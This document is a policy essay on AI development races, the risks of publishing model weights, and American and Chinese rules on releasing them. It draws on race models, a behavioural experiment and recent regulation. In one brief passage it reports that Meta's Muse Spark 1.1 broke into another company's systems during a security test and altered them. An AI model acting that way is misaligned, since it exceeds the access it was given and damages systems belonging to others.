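The last rule follows from how the trailing team behaves when *e* is 1. That team gains nothing if the leader wins safely, so it drops all its precautions to have any chance of winning. The leader can then take precautions only up to the size of its lead without losing.

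Suppose that μ and *e* are both 1, and that the leader's capability is 0.8. The table gives the chance of a disaster.

| Rival's capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 60% | 30% |

A leader that doesn't know its rival's capability behaves the same way in all three rows. A leader that knows takes more care with safety if the rival is far behind and less if the rival is close. In this example, publishing both capabilities makes the race safer only if the rival is less than half as capable as the leader.

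The average over all possible pairs of teams depends on what is at stake:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 (skill matters more) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 (less enmity) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. The "know nothing" column strongly supports this conclusion, but real developers are never in that position, because they can test their own models. The realistic choice is between the other two columns, where making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk. It adds nine percentage points in the second row and removes fourteen in the third.

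The top Chinese and American public AI models are only months apart, which looks more like the row where the rival has 0.7 than the one where it has 0.1. If the formulas are roughly right, this is the worst situation in which to give both sides an accurate picture of each other. But the formulas include only one winner and one moment of danger, and they assume that every precaution slows development. They also leave out the reason for caution that a company has when it loses customers because its models misbehave.

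Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended this work in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) by varying how much the winner gains and how much safety slows a team down. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous, but that it can help when a team learns it is too far behind to win and stops neglecting safety. In the example above, the trailing team takes no safety precautions however far behind it is, because it loses nothing by doing so.

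### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They paired 338 participants. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

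The results supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players who had shown a dislike of risk in a separate test were not noticeably more careful than others.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analyses, their odds of choosing it were almost twice as high, though this depended on the rest of the situation. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result is fragile because it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113).

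These findings fit the idea that a trailing team takes more risks, but the researchers found them after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The experiment also can't show whether secrecy would have helped, because the groups differed only in their maximum risk, and the researchers never compared players who could see their opponent's position with players who couldn't. That comparison would be cheap to run and would test Armstrong and colleagues' claim much more directly.

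### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A developer can also reveal its progress without meaning to. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned defenders that they had work to do, but it also showed competitors how good its model was at finding flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines how such a warning affects a race.

In Ding's model, a laboratory finds evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning proves the danger but gives no direct information about the laboratory's progress. A rival then decides whether to speed up, which it wants to do only if the laboratory is probably at an advanced stage, because then there is a valuable lead to contest. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

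Suppose that 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and that a rival finds it worth speeding up if it thinks the chance of this is at least 50%. Let a rival's acceleration cost an advanced laboratory 2 and a less advanced one 1. Publishing a warning has a benefit, *b*, and a cost that varies evenly between 0 and 10. Ding's formulas then give these results for every 1,000 dangerous findings:

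| | *b* = 2 | *b* = 3, after a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 60 of 600 | 90 of 600 |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 60 of 400 | 90 of 400 |
| Total warnings | 120 | 180 |
| Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | 50% | 75% |
| Warnings followed by acceleration | 60 | 135 |

The subsidy increases the number of warnings by half, but more than doubles the number of times a rival speeds up. An official who looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because in both columns half of them come from advanced laboratories.

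Laboratories can still have good reason to warn about dangers. Ding shows that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its warnings reduce that risk overall, even counting the rival's response, because otherwise it would not choose to warn. A subsidy removes that guarantee, because a laboratory may then publish warnings for the money. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce how often a public warning speeds up a rival.

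There is some evidence that developers respond to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The evidence that Mythos prompted a response is weaker. OpenAI expanded its programme for trusted security researchers soon after Anthropic's announcement, but that programme had been running since February, and public records don't show that Anthropic changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published benchmark results with its warning, so competitors did not have to infer much.

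### Bostrom on which kinds of openness help

These theoretical models all deal with what teams know about each other. Publishing weights also gives rivals the capability itself, which affects the race separately. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, suppose the leader publishes a model that raises its rival to 0.7. The lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and if both capabilities are public, the chance of a disaster rises from 70% to 90%. Both teams already knew each other's capabilities, so the increase comes entirely from giving the rival a better model.

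In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about science, code, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about science and code would mostly do good in the short run, by spreading useful technology. He worried that in the long run it would make the AI race closer, leaving the leader less time to pause for safety.

Bostrom also saw a benefit in openness, since a small group is less likely to monopolise the technology if many groups have it. This is close to Forethought's main objection to a single government project. Someone who fears dictatorship more than accidents could therefore accept Bostrom's analysis and still favour publishing.

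He thought much better of openness about safety methods and goals. A rival that copies a safety method becomes safer without necessarily getting faster. He favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and monitor its plans.

Bostrom wrote before anyone had published a powerful language model, and the companies racing since then were close together anyway. His argument applies most clearly to a leader publishing its best model. When a trailing company such as Moonshot AI publishes a model, the leaders mainly learn how much of their lead remains.

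### How to reveal ability without giving it away

A developer that wants to show what it can do without helping others to copy it has several options short of publishing weights.

A company can publish a measure of its progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the history of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. Loss is often converted to perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of an even choice among ten possible next tokens. Pachocki proposed that each company set limits on pretraining loss and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve.

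A loss curve contains no instructions for building anything, but it also leaves out everything developers add in post-training, as Kaplan notes. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 would not have shown up on such a curve. Two companies' curves are also hard to compare unless both measure loss on the same text.

A company can report how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record every job its chips do, have auditors check the record, and publish the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company agrees to slow down. They admit that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Rivals would learn how much effort a company was putting into capabilities, but not how good its models were.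 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its AI agents.

A developer can also let outsiders examine its internal data and report only their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

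Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

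Readers therefore know how much they are missing, which is more than they know about most companies' claims, but they still can't check the result. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. When experts might interpret the same evidence differently, a second evaluator with the same access would be very useful. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations.

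The redactions may have protected Anthropic's methods, but they could not hide the conclusion that its research is speeding up. In Ding's model, such news makes a rival hurry. A developer could avoid this by giving the full assessment only to a government, but that would leave the public and most researchers uninformed.

Foreign governments would also have to trust the evaluator. American officials can accept METR's word or demand to see the evidence. Chinese officials cannot demand this of an American company, and might suspect that a reassuring report was meant to mislead them. They would probably want to choose their own evaluators, but this raises the same problem as treaty inspection, because it would let a rival's experts near the weights. Anyone can test downloaded weights without having to trust an evaluator.

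## Rules on releasing weights in the United States and China

The United States and China have both let developers publish weights freely so far, but both governments began to reconsider in 2026. The United States set up a safety review that seems to exclude open models, while China drafted export controls that would cover some of them.

### American policy up to July 2026

In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024, comparing three policies: restricting such releases, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them.

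NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives two main reasons for restricting weights. Restriction could keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and could stop rival countries from building on American work. But it would slow safety research, might drive investment and researchers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing theirs. Some people who wrote to the agency argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, because American courts have treated some computer code as speech.

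NTIA recommended that the government keep testing open models and be ready to act, because it thought the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. That was reasonable in 2024, when open models were far worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 is now. But monitoring only works if the government hires people who can test models well and officials act on bad results.

A week before Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that was mainly about chips but also covered some model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. It would not have needed one to publish the weights online, because the department judged that the benefits of published weights outweighed their risks for the time being.

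The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was free to download. Each stronger open release, including one from China, could therefore have exempted more American closed models.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would burden companies and hold back innovation. That July the White House published an AI Action Plan that supported open models. The plan argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the government should want those standards to be American. It left the decision to publish with each developer.

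By July 2026 the most popular open models were Chinese, and some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes these proposals as retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, led a campaign against the proposals, and no ban followed.

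Export controls would have been a poor way to stop Americans from using Chinese models, because they limit what Americans send abroad. They could make it harder for Moonshot AI to buy American chips, but they wouldn't stop a company in Ohio from downloading Moonshot's Kimi. The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign technology that threatens national security, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That ban also cut off updates. Antivirus software soon becomes much less useful without them, but a downloaded model keeps working.

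### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. National security agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above a secret threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
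3. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer can then release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside could catch a mistake. It wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the tests. These centres already handle secret work and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, because none exist. Keeping the threshold secret has some purpose because a developer could tune a model to score just below a published one. There seems to be less reason to keep a water company from knowing what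 it has to do to qualify as a trusted partner.

MacCarthy thinks the review is "voluntary in name only", because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused. The order that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days that same month makes the threat believable.

The administration drew up a framework for the review in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't be sure whether it covers open models. MacCarthy reports that it "apparently" excludes both American and Chinese open models. The order, as the Federation describes it, doesn't require this exclusion, because it selects models by their hacking ability and an open model can pass that threshold as easily as a closed one. If MacCarthy is right, officials probably chose the exclusion later. He attributes the exclusion partly to the industry campaign.

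One practical reason for it might be that a developer can't give trusted partners a head start with a file that everyone can download. But the developer could let the government and the partners use the model first and publish the weights afterwards.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into another company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the framework excludes open models, publishing the weights would by itself exempt version 1.2 from the review.

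### China's draft export catalogue

Chinese leaders have supported open models but kept the option of stopping them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for secure and controllable AI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, published in August, Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He doubted that fear of dissidents would make officials restrict open models, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thought it entirely possible that hacking would lead them to do so.

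Officials had been discussing limits since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Companies can't export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted.

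China's lists of prohibited and restricted technology exports both cover AI for hacking. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give AI-driven generation of malicious code as an example of a prohibited technology. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted. The prohibited list also includes the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

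The draft reportedly restricts a large model if it meets any one of three tests. Two concern size: training that took 10²⁶ operations, or 2 trillion total weights. The rules for the developer then depend on how the model leaves China. The table follows Xie and Huang's report of the ministry's explanation.

| What the Chinese developer does with a restricted model | How the draft would treat it |
|---|---|
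| Publishes the weights | An export, with an automatic licence or similar easy approval |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export that can get the same easy approval |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | An export that normally needs a full licence |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's device | Not an export of the model |

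Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, would be outside the controls.

These rules restrict open release surprisingly little. A foreign bank that paid Moonshot AI to install a restricted model could wait months for a licence, while anyone could download the same model as soon as Moonshot AI had filed a form. The withdrawn American rule also treated publication more leniently than private transfers, but it let developers publish without applying first, as a Chinese developer would have to. Beijing would therefore know about each release in advance and could later make approval harder to get. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise describes the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so.

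Part of the proposal took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The purpose is to gauge demand and spot risks, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Publishing weights under an open licence might count as licensing for use abroad, since it permits foreigners to use the technology, but the registration form is clearly meant for deals with a known buyer.

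The public could comment until November 15. By early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue, which would leave the registration rule in force.

Chinese companies kept releasing model weights in the meantime. GLM-5.3's weights were available by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

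### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was the world's largest open model when it came out, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Its size is 40% above the reported limit, so a new model this large would be restricted regardless of its capabilities.

K3 would probably not reach the training limit of 10²⁶ operations. If it uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, it would need about 170 trillion tokens of text to reach the limit, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 would have needed 17 times as much training to reach the limit.

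The controls would not apply to K3, because its weights have been public since the summer. If Moonshot AI planned to finish an equally large successor after the catalogue took effect, it would have three main choices. It could apply for the automatic licence and publish the weights, keep them in China and sell access to foreigners without a licence, or reduce the model to 1.9 trillion weights to stay under the size limit.

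A limit on the number of weights can miss models that are good at hacking. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights, far below the limit, but in October it was the best open model at hacking. The draft might still cover it as a tool for finding software flaws or writing malicious code, depending on how broadly officials read those entries, since any good programming model can do some of both. If they read the ban on malicious code broadly, it could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best programming models. The ministry's promise that nearly all AI technology will remain free to export suggests a narrower reading.

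### Delayed release and vetted users

A government could choose something between free publication and a ban. The table compares four such rules.

| Rule | Who enforces it | Copies already downloaded | If only one country adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish after a delay | The developer, or a regulator if the delay is compulsory | No effect | Foreign developers may publish an equal model first |
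| Access for vetted users only | The developer, or a government that approves users | No effect | Other users can turn to foreign open models |
| No release above a tested level of ability | A testing agency with power to block release | Websites and cloud companies can stop offering the model, but private copies remain | It stops only that country's developers |
| The same tests for open and closed models | The same agency | The same | Foreign developers can ignore it unless they want access to the market |

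NTIA describes a staged release, in which the developer gives more people access as it learns how they use the model. One commenter wanted developers to publish weights only after a period of limited access had revealed no serious harm. A fixed delay is easier to enforce, because anyone can check a date, but it may end before defenders are ready or last long after the danger has passed.

How much a delay achieves depends heavily on which country adopts it. Suppose an American company finishes a dangerous closed model. A Chinese open developer matches it three months later, and an American open developer matches it six months after the closed model was finished. These are roughly the gaps Raschka measured in December for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. A delay rule then makes each open developer wait six more months before releasing its weights.

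| Who has the rule | Chinese weights published | American weights published | First month anyone can download an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 |
| United States only | Month 3 | Month 12 | 3 |
| China only | Month 9 | Month 6 | 6 |
| Both | Month 9 | Month 12 | 9 |

If only the United States adopted the rule, defenders would gain no time here, and Chinese developers would have another six months without American competition. If only China adopted it, defenders would gain three months. So as long as Chinese developers lead in open models, Beijing has more power than Washington over when a model with a dangerous ability becomes free to download. If both countries adopted the rule, defenders would have nine months instead of three, unless a company elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, published an equal model first.

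An American delay would gain time if a leading American company wanted to publish its best model, because no Chinese company could release an equal model for three months.

Vetting works best when approved users reach the model through a service, as they do with Claude Mythos Preview, because the developer can then close an account. Some users need the weights themselves, for example to analyse confidential data on their own computers, but each copy could leak. If 50 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of losing them in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%, compared with about 5% for five organisations. A developer could therefore share weights with a few well-protected laboratories but not safely with a whole industry.

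Vetting also gives someone the power to decide who is trustworthy. At present that is mostly the developers. Order 14409 would give the government a say, and the lack of published criteria could favour companies with good political connections. China's exemption for services would make vetting easy for its developers by letting them sell a restricted model to selected foreigners without a licence.

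### Limits based on what a model can do

Governments have mostly used size to decide which models to control, because a developer knows how many weights its model has and roughly how much computing it took to train. But size is a poor guide to ability, and people can do some kinds of harm with a small model. NTIA notes that people make sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion weights, the minimum size its report covers.

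A limit based on tests would target the danger more directly. An agency might forbid the release of any model, whatever its size, that could break into a company network without help. For an open model, the agency would have to test a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would also need to set the limit some way below the level officials fear, because later post-training could make the model more capable.

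The agency would also have to decide whether to relax the limit as other models improved. The American export rule of 2025 would have relaxed automatically when a better open model appeared, and China's ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from its catalogue. A fixed limit would eventually forbid companies from publishing what people can already download elsewhere. Relaxing it avoids this, but the least careful developer then determines what everyone else may release.

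Such a limit can still benefit a country that adopts it alone. In the United States, it would stop an American company from giving away the whole American lead at once by publishing a model better than anything China had released. It would not affect Chinese models, and a court might find that it restricted speech. China's government faces no comparable legal obstacle, and Webster notes that it can stop a release by legal or other means.

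### Equal testing, and bans after release

MacCarthy wants compulsory tests for open and closed models, with a ban on any model that fails. He accepts that people can remove an open model's safeguards, but argues that open models should not be exempt, because people can also get around a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. He is right that a weak safeguard can still be worth having. But the developer of a closed model controls fine-tuning and can stop it, and distillation usually produces a weaker model. Equal testing should therefore mean the same limit on harm for both kinds of model, with open models tested on the assumption that people will remove their safeguards.

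The strongest objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who points out that published weights spread around the world "in minutes". MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. He compares a ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns.

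A ban enforced through cloud companies would work better on larger models. Kimi K3 needs three servers with eight advanced chips each, which few criminals own, so the ban would be a real obstacle. GLM-5.3 can run on one such server, and a small model can run on a laptop. The weights would also remain on sites outside American control, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A ban could therefore keep a very large model from many amateurs and nearly all businesses, but not from a foreign army or a well-funded gang. Defenders such as Hugging Face would also lose access to the model.

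MacCarthy admits that American law can't easily reach offshore data centres and foreign companies. He would require companies to pass the tests before they could access the American market, and use that requirement as leverage in talks with China. The leverage would vary by company. Moonshot AI would lose the fees that American cloud companies pay to resell Kimi K3, while DeepSeek, which earns nothing when others run its free models, would mainly lose influence.

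The United States can also act alone to slow the next Chinese models by limiting the chips Chinese companies use for training. A November rule closed a loophole that had let them rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement of the controls, together with an end to exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, would give America twelve times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of six. Chip controls don't affect models that are already public, and they may encourage open release, because a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese developers publish their models.
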